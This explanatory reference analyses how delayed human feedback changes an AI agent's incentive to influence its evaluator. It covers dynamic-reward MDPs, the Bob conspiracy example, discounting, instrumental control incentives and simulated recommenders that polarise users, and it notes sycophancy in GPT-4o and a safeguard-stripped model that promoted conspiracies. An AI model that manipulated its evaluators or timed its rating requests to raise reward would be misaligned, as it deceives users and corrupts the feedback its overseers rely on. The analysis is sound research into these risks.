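# How feedback delay changes an AI agent's incentive to influence its evaluator

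## An agent judged by a person it can change

Many AI systems learn from people's judgements of what they do. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (any system that chooses actions) receives a number, the reward, after it acts, and training makes the actions that brought more reward more frequent. When the reward comes from a person's judgement, that person is the evaluator. The agent can then get a higher reward either by doing better by the evaluator's present standards or by changing the evaluator so that they rate the same behaviour more highly. How much reward the agent can gain by changing the evaluator depends in part on when the evaluator gives the judgement.

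Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to handle a quarrel with a colleague. In one arrangement, the user rates the answer immediately. In another, the company asks for a rating of the same answer a month later, after the user has had thirty more conversations with the assistant. By then, the user may have changed. They know how the advice turned out, and the assistant has had thirty more chances to shape their idea of good advice, or simply to win their affection.

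Developers already have to choose between early and late judgements. OpenAI includes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals that train ChatGPT, and in 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) adds that OpenAI looks at whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly. Whether a user returns next month is also a late judgement, made after any influence ChatGPT has had on them by then.

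A user can change measurably within a month. In a 28-day study reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences about whom to confide in shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people at first found an AI that sought a relationship with them engaging, but its appeal declined over the month, so their early preferences overstated their later approval. By the time users give a late rating, they may therefore have grown fonder of the AI or tired of it. Determining whether an agent gains by causing such changes requires a model of the agent's choices.

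### States, actions, rewards and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state, s. For the assistant, the state might be the conversation so far. The agent picks an action, a, such as a particular reply, and a transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each possible next state, s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to each transition.

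A policy, written π, is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. Running a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and an optimal policy is one for which the expected sum of those rewards is as large as possible:

E_π[ Σ R(s, a, s′) ], with the sum running over all H steps that count.

An optimal policy maximises the sum of rewards, so it may accept a smaller reward now to get a larger one later. Suppose that one action brings a reward of 5 and leads to a state with no further reward, while another brings 2 and leads to a state where the next action brings 10. Over two steps, an optimal policy takes the second action, for a total of 12 instead of 5. In the same way, it can be optimal to annoy an evaluator now if that leads to better ratings later. "Optimal" here means scoring highest on the objective. A system in training may only approximate the optimal policy, or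 may not learn it at all, and nothing in the model implies that the system has intentions.

### Adding the evaluator to the model

An ordinary MDP has a single reward function, which stays the same throughout. That suits a board game. It suits a person's opinion less well, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five components:

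- S, the set of states of the world outside the evaluator;
- Θ, the set of evaluator states, each written θ;
- A, the set of actions;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), a transition function that gives the probability of the next world state and the next evaluator state together;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

Most of what is new is in the last two items. Because the transition is joint, one action can change both the world and the person, and the agent's policy can take both into account. Because each θ has its own reward function, the same event can have several values, one for each condition the evaluator might be in when judging it. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which Θ has only one member.

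The evaluator state, which Carroll and colleagues call a cognitive state, covers anything inside the person that affects a judgement, including preferences, beliefs and mood. A person can therefore judge the same action differently at different times without any deep change of character. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want an assistant to serve them another. Someone who said in the morning that they would refuse a doughnut may eat one in the afternoon. A reader who believes that an assistant checked its sources will rate its answer higher than they would after learning that it did not.

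Carroll and colleagues treat a change in hunger or a corrected belief as a change in a person's reward function, though they concede that this is debatable. One could instead look for a true reward function underneath such fluctuations, but they argue that a developer never sees that function, if there is one. A developer sees only what a reward-learning method (a technique that infers what people value from their ratings or choices) produces for a person in a particular condition. To recover the true function, either the method would have to remove every bias from the feedback, which earlier theoretical work shows to be impossible in general, or the person would have to be fully informed and impartial, which nobody is. This is a strong argument about practice, though it leaves open whether a true function exists. A trained agent responds to the reward it receives, and that reward changes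 whether the person has formed a new conviction or slept badly.

### Why a larger state does not settle whose judgement counts

One apparent shortcut is to put θ into the state, since the state is supposed to contain everything relevant. A single reward function could then take the enlarged state (s, θ) as input, and the problem would again be an ordinary MDP.

Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the evaluator's condition to the state can mean two things. It may mean that the evaluator's condition at each step determines the reward for that step. This is a definite objective, known as real-time reward, but enlarging the state gives no reason to choose it. The reward function has access to the evaluator's condition both before the action (θ) and after it (θ′), and this reading simply uses the first. Alternatively, the proposal may leave open how θ and θ′ should enter the reward, in which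 case it does not settle which of the evaluator's judgments should count.

The distinction matters in practice because people have views about times when they will be different. A person can object today to being manipulated next year, even if they will be happy with it then. A DR-MDP represents that objection as the value today's reward function assigns to next year's events. A reward function that depends only on the θ at the time of each event leaves the objection out.

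Carroll and colleagues prove that for any rule that scores whole histories of states, evaluator states and actions, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. The MDP's state includes the entire history, and the agent receives all its reward at the end. Someone still has to choose the scoring rule, and deciding when to collect a rating is part of that choice, because the evaluator may be in a different state a month later than right after the agent acts.

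Some later work leaves the choice partly open and limits the change itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which also tracks a person's preferences as a state that interaction can shift, proposes a cap on the total shift over a period and another on the shift in any one step. Such caps still need a measure of distance between two sets of preferences and a baseline to compare against. In education, for instance, the baseline might be how much a human tutor changes pupils' preferences.

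### Bob and the conspiracy content

The smallest useful case has one evaluator, Bob, and an AI agent that can show him conspiracy theories. Nothing in the outside world changes, so the state s can be omitted. Bob has two evaluator states, natural and influenced, and he starts out natural. At each step, the agent chooses either influence or inaction. Influence means showing Bob the content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If the agent chooses inaction, Bob is natural at the next step, even if he was influenced before.

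| | Inaction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's judgement | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's judgement | −100 | +100 |
| Bob's state at the next step | natural | influenced |

Each of the first two rows is a complete reward function that applies at every step, whatever Bob's condition is then. Natural Bob assigns −100 to conspiracy content even when he would have become a believer and would enjoy it. Influenced Bob wants the content to continue even when he would have stopped believing.

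No policy is best under both natural Bob's and influenced Bob's reward functions. Over ten steps, if the agent never influences Bob, natural Bob's total is 10 × 10 = 100 and influenced Bob's is −1,000. If it always influences him, the totals are −1,000 and +1,000. Five steps of each action give −450 and 0, which is best for neither. In general, if the agent chooses influence k times in H steps, natural Bob's total is 10H − 110k and influenced Bob's is 200k − 100H, so natural Bob's total is highest at k = 0 and influenced Bob's at k = H. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP of this kind normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is optimal under every reward function the evaluator could come to have.

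That argument depends only on how each Bob ranks inaction and influence. Natural Bob prefers inaction and influenced Bob prefers influence, and multiplying either one's rewards by a thousand would not change the conflict. The exact figures matter once an objective adds the two Bobs' rewards together, because the sum assumes that a point from either Bob is worth the same. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers and economists dispute this assumption. They also consider the objection that natural Bob, if he really minded, would report a penalty large enough to outweigh all the later rewards from his influenced self. They reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own figures in response, and the two could keep outdoing each other forever. This answers the objection about strategic reporting, but it does not show that −100 and +100 are the right sizes. Bob's numbers can show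 that an effect is possible, but they don't estimate how strong it is in real users.

The numbers also don't determine whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same structure, in which Diana is lying tired on the sofa and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana gives inaction +10 and a nudge −100, while energised Diana gives inaction −100 and a nudge +100. Many readers who side with natural Bob will side with energised Diana, even though the two problems are mathematically identical. Calling influence "profitable" is therefore a claim about the agent's reward, not the person's welfare.

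Bob is a caricature, but researchers have measured something like the first step of his story. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,092 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o from which training had removed nearly all safeguards. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, participants' belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale in a single conversation. These participants rated the strength of the model's arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 among those it argued out of the theory, and they also found it more collaborative. Standard GPT-4o persuaded people about as well, while the newer GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

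The experiment differs from Bob's case in two ways that matter for delay. First, participants started near the middle of the scale, at 55 on average, so they had no equivalent of natural Bob's −100, and the comparison group had just heard an AI argue against an idea they found half plausible. The higher ratings therefore do not show that persuasion earned more than leaving people alone would have. Second, Bob reverts as soon as the agent stops, whereas Costello and colleagues reversed the effect with a second conversation that rebutted the false claims. This cut belief by 19.2 points, leaving it below where it had started. The reversal does not show how much of the new belief would have lasted a month without correction, and a rating given after a month depends on that.

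Suppose the designers now ask Bob for his verdict some time after each action instead of immediately. This delay could strengthen or weaken the agent's incentive to change him. It may give the agent more chances to influence Bob before he answers, but it may also give the influence time to wear off, or give Bob time to find out how his new beliefs have harmed him.

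## Delay, intervening interactions, horizon and discounting

Postponing Bob's verdict can change several things at once, and four quantities keep them apart:

- the feedback delay, d, is the interval between an action and the moment the evaluator judges it;
- the intervening interactions, n, are the occasions within that interval on which the agent can act on the evaluator, not counting the judged action itself;
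- the optimization horizon, H, is the number of steps whose rewards count when training chooses the policy;
- the discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future.

Each can change while the other three stay fixed, as in these hypothetical pairs of systems.

| What changes | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| d | A user rates advice after an hour, with no contact in between | The user rates it after a month, with no contact in between |
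| n | A user rates advice after a month, with no contact in between | The user rates it after a month of daily conversations |
| H | Training rewards a video app for a click on the next video only | Training rewards it for clicks on the next 100 videos |
| γ | The app counts 100 clicks with γ = 0.9 | The app counts 100 clicks with γ = 0.99 |

Even if a user stays away for the whole month, the advice itself may have changed them by the time they rate it. Outside such constructed pairs, d and n tend to rise together. In the 28-day study by Shi and colleagues, for instance, participants had another conversation each day, so comparing the first day with the last cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of the conversations.

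The training objective, not the user's schedule, sets H and γ. H excludes rewards after a fixed step, while γ gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. The video app gets its clicks immediately, so d is zero whatever H and γ are. An app trained on 100 clicks can still gain from changing a viewer's tastes if the change brings in more clicks fifty videos later. With γ = 0.9, a click fifty videos ahead is worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 of a click now. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 0.6. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

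Most published results on influence vary the horizon H but hold the delay d fixed. A finding that a longer horizon encourages influence therefore does not establish what effect later ratings have.

### Ratings that arrive late

Suppose a user rates an answer today, but the company's server stores the rating for a month before passing it to the agent. This delays the reward but not the judgement, which the user formed today.

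*Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of delay. The agent may learn the state late, its action may take effect late, or it may collect the cost of an action late. A cost is a negative reward, so the stored rating is an example of late collection.

To see what late collection does, let r_t be the reward for the action at step t. If rewards arrive on time, the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards, is

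G = Σ γ^t r_t, with t running from 0 to H − 1.

If every reward arrives d steps late, the reward for step t arrives at step t + d and is multiplied by γ^(t+d). The return becomes

Σ γ^(t+d) r_t = γ^d Σ γ^t r_t = γ^d G.

If γ is above zero, γ^d is the same positive number for every policy, so the policy with the highest return still has it. This also holds for expected returns, because late delivery does not change what happens in the world. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on learning from delayed rewards, proves that two processes with the same transition probabilities and policy produce any given sequence of states and actions with equal probability, even if their rewards differ.

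Take the earlier choice between an action that brings 5 and then nothing, and one that brings 2 and then 10. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 5 and 11.9. If every reward arrives thirty steps late, both shrink by a factor of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, to 3.7 and 8.8. The agent should still take the action that starts with 2. (This and the other worked figures in this section are the reference's own arithmetic.)

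Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht's results rest on the same idea, that a process may collect costs at a different stage from the one that caused them, as long as it discounts them properly. This lets them convert a process with constant or random delays into one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space.

The condition about discounting matters when some rewards are delayed longer than others. Say one action brings a reward of 10 at once and another brings 12 after thirty steps. With γ = 0.99, an agent that discounts by date of arrival values the 12 at only 8.9 and prefers the 10, while an agent that credits each reward to the step that earned it prefers the 12. If every reward had the same delay d, discounting by arrival would multiply them all by γ^d and wouldn't change which action the agent prefers.

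The ranking can also change if the episode (one run of the process) ends before the last rewards arrive. If the agent counts only rewards that arrive within H steps, a delay of d steps excludes the rewards for its last d actions. In the two-step example, a one-step delay leaves only the reward for the first action, which is 5 for the worse policy and 2 for the better one, so the worse policy ranks higher. A myopic agent, with H = 1, would receive no reward. Designers can prevent this loss by continuing to collect rewards for d steps after the last action.

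Even when late delivery leaves the best policy unchanged, it can make that policy harder to learn. Liotet explains that late rewards slow learning but hardly matter for final performance, provided the agent can tell which action produced each reward. He calls the delay anonymous if the agent can't match rewards to actions. A monthly satisfaction score for thirty conversations poses a similar problem because it doesn't identify which conversation pleased or annoyed the user. Liotet also distinguishes rewards that are collected late from sparse rewards, such as the single 1 or 0 a chess program receives for a whole game. The monthly score is sparse in this sense, and it is also a late judgement if the user forms it at the end of the month.

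Delays in observation or action can lower the best achievable return, so results about them do not carry over to late ratings. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) gives an example with two states. At each step the world switches state with probability p, whatever the agent does, and the agent earns 1 if the action that takes effect matches the current state. If actions take effect m steps late, the best average reward per step is (1 + (2p − 1)^m)/2. With p = 0.9, this is 1 without delay and 0.66 with a delay of five steps. As the delay grows, it approaches 0.5, the average reward from guessing. With p = 1, the agent can predict every switch, so the delay does not lower its reward.

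*Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Walsh, Nouri and colleagues, 2007) studies agents that receive both the state and the reward k steps late, as happens when controlling a Mars rover from Earth. Such an agent has to plan from the last state it saw and the k actions it has taken since. With two actions and a delay of thirty steps, there are about a billion possible action sequences for each state. Walsh and colleagues prove that the general planning problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. If only the reward is late, the agent still sees the current state and does not face this difficulty.

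An agent that learns from people, however, rarely sees the whole state. For example, it cannot observe a user's mood directly, and a rating may be its best evidence. Liotet points out that when an agent observes the state late but receives rewards on time, the rewards carry information about the state it cannot yet see. An assistant could learn from an immediate rating that a user is irritated today, in time to adapt. Storing the rating for a month withholds that information, which could change what the agent can do. The γ^d result therefore depends on the assumption that the agent does not need the ratings to decide how to act.

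Researchers studying delays often set aside late collection of reward because it is fairly harmless in an ordinary MDP. Liotet and *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026), a paper on several agents learning together, both concentrate on late observation and late action. Their reward functions do not depend on when someone makes a judgement.

### Judgements formed late

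Now suppose that the company does not ask for the rating until a month after the answer, when a different evaluator state may produce the judgement. A DR-MDP can represent this by applying the reward function of step t + d to the action of step t:

J_d(π) = E_π[ Σ γ^t R_θ(t+d)(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1.

Here θ(t+d) is the evaluator state d steps after the action. The notation for this delayed-evaluation objective, and for the family obtained by varying d, is this reference's own. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time reward and final reward, but none has a variable delay.

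The evaluator judges what happened at step t, however large d is. Suppose the agent shows Bob conspiracy content at step 0. If the designers ask him to judge it immediately, he gives −100. If a server then stores that judgement for one step, the agent receives −100γ, which is still negative. If the designers instead wait one step before asking, the content has influenced Bob by then and he gives +100. Discounting cannot change the sign of the feedback, so asking Bob later can reverse a preference that only delivering his judgement later would not.

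In the formula, d sets the time of the evaluator state, H sets the number of terms and γ sets their weights. The intervening interactions have no symbol because they enter through the actions available to the agent between t and t + d. On a step without contact, the agent can only choose inaction. Suppose the designers ask Bob two steps after the agent first shows him the content. Without contact in between (n = 0), he has reverted to his natural state and gives −100. With the same delay but one contact in between (n = 1), the agent can show him more content, keep him influenced and get +100.

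The formula here discounts each judgement from the step of the action. Discounting from the step at which the rating arrives would lead to the same choice of policy, because with a fixed d it only multiplies everything by γ^d. The evaluator judges the last counted action d steps after the agent takes it, so what happens during those steps matters. The designers have to decide whether the agent may keep influencing the evaluator during that time.

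They could also collect every outstanding judgement when the episode ends, replacing t + d with H wherever t + d is larger. Under that rule, d = 0 gives real-time reward and any d of at least H gives final reward. Final reward imposes a longer delay on earlier actions. In an episode of thirty steps, the evaluator judges the first action thirty steps later and the last action only one step later. Replacing real-time reward with final reward in an experiment may therefore not have the same effect as postponing every rating by, say, a week.

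### Episode length and planning depth

Carroll and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of the horizon H. It can be the length of an episode, so that the agent optimizes the total reward up to a fixed end. The best action in a given state may then depend on how much time is left. Or H can be a planning depth, where the interaction continues and the agent makes a new plan at every step, always looking H steps ahead. The agent then treats the same state in the same way whenever it occurs.

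Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can stay or go. Staying gives a reward and leaves the agent in the same position. Going gives a larger reward once and nothing afterwards. If, for example, staying gives a reward of 1 and going gives 2, the best policy in a ten-step episode is to stay nine times and then go, for a total of 11. An agent with a planning depth of ten makes the same plan at its first step, but it carries out only the first action and then plans again over the next ten steps. Each new plan puts going last, so the agent stays forever and receives 1 per step.

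The difference is even clearer with a horizon of one step. An agent with a planning depth of one goes immediately, collects 2 and never earns anything again. An agent trained in one-step episodes also goes, but if every episode restarts from the original position, it collects 2 each time and its training never includes the loss that follows. A simulated user can be reset in the same way, but a real person keeps any changes from the previous conversation.

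The two meanings can even change which version of the evaluator the agent serves. Under initial reward, an agent that optimizes a whole episode uses the evaluator's judgement from the start of the episode, while one that replans at every step uses the evaluator's judgement at that step. If Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist halfway through, the replanning agent starts serving the influenced Bob, while the other agent still serves the original Bob.

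Suppose the evaluator judges each action thirty steps later and the agent is myopic, meaning that it counts only the reward for its current action. The rating depends on the evaluator's state thirty steps from now, which the agent's next 29 actions may affect. To predict the rating, the agent must assume something about those actions, such as that it will do nothing or continue with its present policy. If training instead adjusts all thirty actions to raise that one rating, the agent coordinates thirty steps of behaviour even though it counts only one reward. Limiting the horizon to one reward (H = 1) prevents this only if training optimises each action solely for that action's own rating.

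### Delays the agent can choose

In the cases so far, the designers fix the delay in advance, as when a company sends a rating form after thirty days regardless of what the assistant does. An assistant might instead decide when to ask the user for a rating. Asking is then one of its actions, and its policy determines the delay d.

*Markov Decision Processes with Observation Costs* analyses a related problem in which the agent learns the state only at times it selects and incurs a penalty for each observation. An optimal strategy covers both when to observe and what to do afterwards, and the state has to include the time since the last observation. An agent that chooses when to ask for ratings would similarly have to track which actions are still unrated and for how long. However, choosing when to ask also determines which evaluator state supplies the reward, whereas observing a state does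 not change the reward function.

An agent that chooses when to ask for feedback can get higher ratings without influencing the user. Suppose a user gives the assistant 4 points on good days and 2 on bad days, half their days are good, and their mood develops exactly as it would if the assistant did nothing. A form sent on a fixed date gets 3 points on average, while an assistant that can recognise a good day and wait for one gets 4. The extra point comes from choosing a favourable moment rather than from influence, but a developer who saw only the higher ratings could mistake it for better advice or for manipulation.

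The discount factor matters again here, because policies can differ in how long they wait. If each step is a day and the agent discounts rewards by when they arrive, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 4 is worth more than an immediate reward of 2 as long as it arrives within 68 days. With γ = 0.9, the agent would wait at most six days for it.

An agent can also combine influence with choosing when to ask for a rating. If it shows Bob conspiracy content, it gets a higher rating by asking one step later, when he gives +100 instead of −100. If it may skip ratings and an unrated action counts as zero, it can also avoid asking whenever it expects a negative rating. Designers can stop the agent from choosing when to ask by fixing the date in advance or drawing it at random, and by requiring a rating for every action, but the agent could still influence Bob before that date.

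In many real systems, neither the designers nor the agent decides when feedback arrives. Some users leave a rating only when they are delighted or annoyed, so the assistant's behaviour affects when they respond as well as what they say. Liotet notes more generally that an agent can change a delay directly through its actions or indirectly through the state. In 2023 he knew of no reinforcement learning work on such delays.

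## What counts as an incentive to influence the evaluator

An agent can get a higher rating without influencing its evaluator. For example, an assistant might wait until a user is having a good day before asking for a rating. If an agent instead turns a user into a conspiracy theorist who rates it more highly, the rating rises because the agent changed the user. To distinguish these cases, we need some idea of how the evaluator would have developed without the agent.

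### Influence as a departure from inaction

Carroll and colleagues build their definitions on that comparison. They assume that the agent can always do nothing, and they call the policy of doing nothing at every step the inaction policy, π_noop. They then define three things:

- the natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of evaluator states (θ₀, θ₁ and so on) when the agent follows the inaction policy;
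- a policy influences the evaluator if it produces a different distribution;
- an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences the evaluator.

In symbols, with ξ^θ standing for the sequence of evaluator states, an influence incentive exists if

P(ξ^θ | π\*) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop) for every optimal policy π\*.

The natural evolution can include a lot of change. If a user would have lost interest in chess by spring anyway, an app that lets this happen does not influence them, but an app that keeps them playing does. The definition compares whole sequences, so timing matters too. An agent that makes Bob a believer in March influences him even if he would have become one in June anyway.

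An effect of any size also counts as influence. An assistant that raises the chance of its user being in a good mood from 50% to 51% influences that user, so almost any assistant that people find useful will influence them. Calling something influence in this sense is therefore not a criticism, and Diana's personal trainer has an influence incentive just as Bob's agent does.

Because of the word "every" in the third definition, an agent has no influence incentive if it can earn the maximum both by changing Bob and by leaving him alone, although training might still produce the policy that changes him. Carroll and colleagues call an evaluator uninfluenceable if all policies lead to the natural evolution, in which case no objective can create an influence incentive.

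Carroll and colleagues' sequence ends with the evaluator state just before the last action, but a late judgement depends on states after that. In this reference, the sequence therefore continues until the evaluator has judged every action, and it always includes the state that follows the last action.

### How large the incentive is

The definition gives only a yes or a no. Comparing short delays with long ones also requires a measure of size, and a simple one is

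Δ = V_influence − V_none.

Here V_influence is the highest expected value of any policy that influences the evaluator, and V_none is the highest expected value of any policy that preserves the evaluator's natural evolution. For real-time reward, V_none is the value an agent achieves by maximising real-time reward on condition that the evaluator develops naturally, which is one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The difference, Δ = V_influence − V_none, is this reference's own measure. If Δ is positive, every optimal policy influences the evaluator. If Δ is zero or negative, at least one optimal policy doesn't influence the evaluator.

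In this example, an agent that doesn't choose at random interacts with Bob for ten steps. The calculations with Δ here are this report's own. Under real-time reward, the best way to influence Bob is to show him conspiracy content at every step. This earns −100 once and +100 nine times, for a total of 800. Inaction earns 100, so Δ is 700. Under initial reward, natural Bob judges every step, and the best way to influence him is to show him the content once. This earns 9 × 10 − 100 = −10, so Δ is −110.

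The delay can also change the sign of Δ. For a single action, Δ is −100 − 10 = −110 if Bob judges it immediately and 100 − 10 = +90 if he judges it one step later.

Doubling every reward doubles Δ, so Δ can be compared between systems only if they measure reward on the same scale. Δ also doesn't measure how much the person changes, since a slight shift in opinion can add more reward than a profound one.

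### What doing nothing would mean

In Bob's case, inaction is easy to identify, but a video app has to show something. Its designers could take inaction to mean a chronological feed, the most popular videos or a random selection, and a user might develop differently under each. A chat assistant that never answers is also an odd baseline, because its users would probably ask someone else.

Carroll and colleagues run into this problem in their own example, where a site can recommend either news or clickbait. They treat recommending news as inaction because they expect a site that ranks posts by votes to show news by default, and they call this choice "somewhat arbitrary". If they had made clickbait the default, an agent that recommended only news would have counted as influencing its users.

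They concede that a baseline is hard to establish in practice, but reply that the definition is still useful for theoretical analysis and that earlier researchers have tried to approximate such baselines. They add that developers should be more careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to specify. That advice is sensible, but it does not supply the missing baseline, and Δ is undefined without one. Someone comparing an early rating with a late one can at least use the same baseline for both, and can repeat the comparison with another baseline to see whether the result holds.

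### Influence as a means to reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach, looking at how the agent gets its reward. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A decision node represents the agent's choice, a utility node represents what the agent tries to maximise, and structure nodes represent everything else. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it decides.

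One of their examples is a recommender that chooses a series of posts for a user and tries to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, since people click on some posts more than others. They also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks:

posts → user's opinions → clicks.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can affect X and doing so changes its utility. The recommender might earn more clicks if it could choose the opinions users held before they joined, but it has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions because no post can change them. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, had already argued that earlier definitions overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy.

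Formally, an instrumental control incentive on X exists if, given what the agent observes,

E[U_(X_d)] ≠ E[U] under every optimal policy.

U is the utility the agent actually gets. U_(X_d) is the utility it would get if X took the value it would have under some decision d, while the agent's actual decision determined everything else. Comparing the two isolates the part of the decision's effect on utility that passes through X.

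Suppose, with invented figures, that the recommender shows a user either ten political posts or ten apolitical ones. Political posts agitate the user early enough to affect clicks on those same posts. An agitated user clicks on six of ten political posts and a calm user on three, while either would click on four of ten apolitical posts. The recommender therefore does best by showing political posts, which get six clicks. If the user saw the same political posts but had the opinions that apolitical posts would have left them with, they would click on three. Because the number of clicks changes from six to three, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

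Three of the six clicks depend on the agent having changed the user's opinions, but Δ, the reward the agent would lose if it had to leave the user alone, is only 2. An agent that may not influence the user can switch to apolitical posts and still earn four clicks, provided those posts leave the user in the same state as inaction would.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. "Allows" means that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, but the actual numbers may not. For example, if agitated users clicked on only three political posts, the path would still be there but the incentive would disappear.

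A designer can therefore rule out an incentive by examining only the system's structure. This method requires knowing what causes what in the system, and it cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Their results cover only a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

### User tampering

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply this test to news and social media apps. They call it user tampering when a recommender changes a user's opinions to increase later engagement.

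The state of Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender is a record of how its recent recommendations have done, such as the number of clicks in each category. They argue that this record leaves out important information about the user. For example, two students join a platform and click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore add a hidden variable for the user's preferences, opinions and interests, which corresponds to the evaluator state θ.

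A recommendation A_x, made at step x, can then lead to reward in two ways:

- A_x → S_(x+1) → R_x. The user clicks on the article or ignores it, the record S changes accordingly, and a click brings a reward at once.
- A_x → θ_(x+1) → S_(x+2) → R_(x+1). The article changes the user's opinions, and the new opinions affect whether they click on the next article.

Whether the user clicks on the current article depends on θ_x, the opinions they held before the recommendation. Changing those opinions can therefore increase reward no earlier than the next recommendation. A myopic agent, which values only R_x, gains nothing from changing them, because no path leads from A_x through θ_(x+1) to R_x.

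Whether an agent has an instrumental control incentive depends on how much a single decision covers. In Everitt and colleagues' example, the agent chooses a whole series of posts at once, so early posts can change opinions in time to affect clicks on later ones. Even an agent that makes only one such decision can have this incentive.

It also depends on the user clicking immediately. Suppose the app instead uses a rating that the user forms one step after seeing the article. The rating of A_x now depends on θ_(x+1), which creates the path

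A_x → θ_(x+1) → rating of A_x.

Even a myopic agent could now gain by changing the user. With a longer delay, every intervening interaction is another decision with a path to the same rating. (This extension to late ratings is the reference's own, as Evans and Kasirzadeh consider immediate engagement.)

Evans and Kasirzadeh distinguish the opportunity to tamper from actual tampering. User tampering is learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to change the user at some step, meaning that doing so can increase its expected reward. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect the user's later preferences. Learnable tampering may never appear in practice, because a particular training run may not discover it.

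Testing for exploitation under this definition requires training a second recommender in an otherwise identical world where users do not respond to what they see, which is possible in a simulation but not with real people. A difference between the two recommenders in a single state is enough to meet the definition. Two training runs can differ in one state by chance, so a careful test would repeat both runs and look for differences that persist.

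### Why the reward function stays intact

Evans and Kasirzadeh call this transition tampering, not reward tampering, even though the user's response determines whether the recommender gets any reward. In their model, the reward function is a fixed rule that gives the recommender a point for a click. The recommender changes the user, which changes the probability that the next recommendation leads to a click. That probability is part of the transition function.

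In the cases of reward function tampering that Evans and Kasirzadeh use for comparison, the reward function has a hidden setting with a correct value that the agent's actions do not affect. The agent earns reward according to its current estimate of that value, so it can gain by corrupting the estimate. A user's opinions are not fixed in this way, because recommendations change the opinions themselves.

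Evans and Kasirzadeh conclude that several proposed defences against reward-function tampering do not carry over to user tampering. These defences work only if the hidden setting has no effect on the next state. A recommender cannot meet that condition, because its state has to record clicks and clicks depend on the user's opinions.

A DR-MDP describes the same app by giving each θ its own reward function. As long as every click is rewarded when it happens, the two descriptions favour the same policies, because the expected reward at each step depends on θ in the same way. The difference matters when the app asks people what they now think of an article they clicked on a month ago. The DR-MDP already includes that judgement as the present θ's reward for a past event, while in Evans and Kasirzadeh's model someone would have to add it as a new kind of event with its own reward.

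### A recommender that polarises simulated users

To test whether a learning algorithm would find and use such an opportunity, Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each time, it recommends a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earns one point if the user clicks. The user has a separate probability of clicking on posts from each source. The recommender doesn't have access to these probabilities, only to counts of how many posts it has recommended from each source and how many of those the user clicked on.

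Training used five users:

| User | Clicks on left-wing post | Clicks on centrist post | Clicks on right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor p, which is above 1 on average. The same rule applies to right-wing users, with the sides swapped. Evans and Kasirzadeh based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views sometimes made people more partisan, though they stress that it greatly simplifies the findings. They also capped every click probability at 0.75, so that no user would click on everything.

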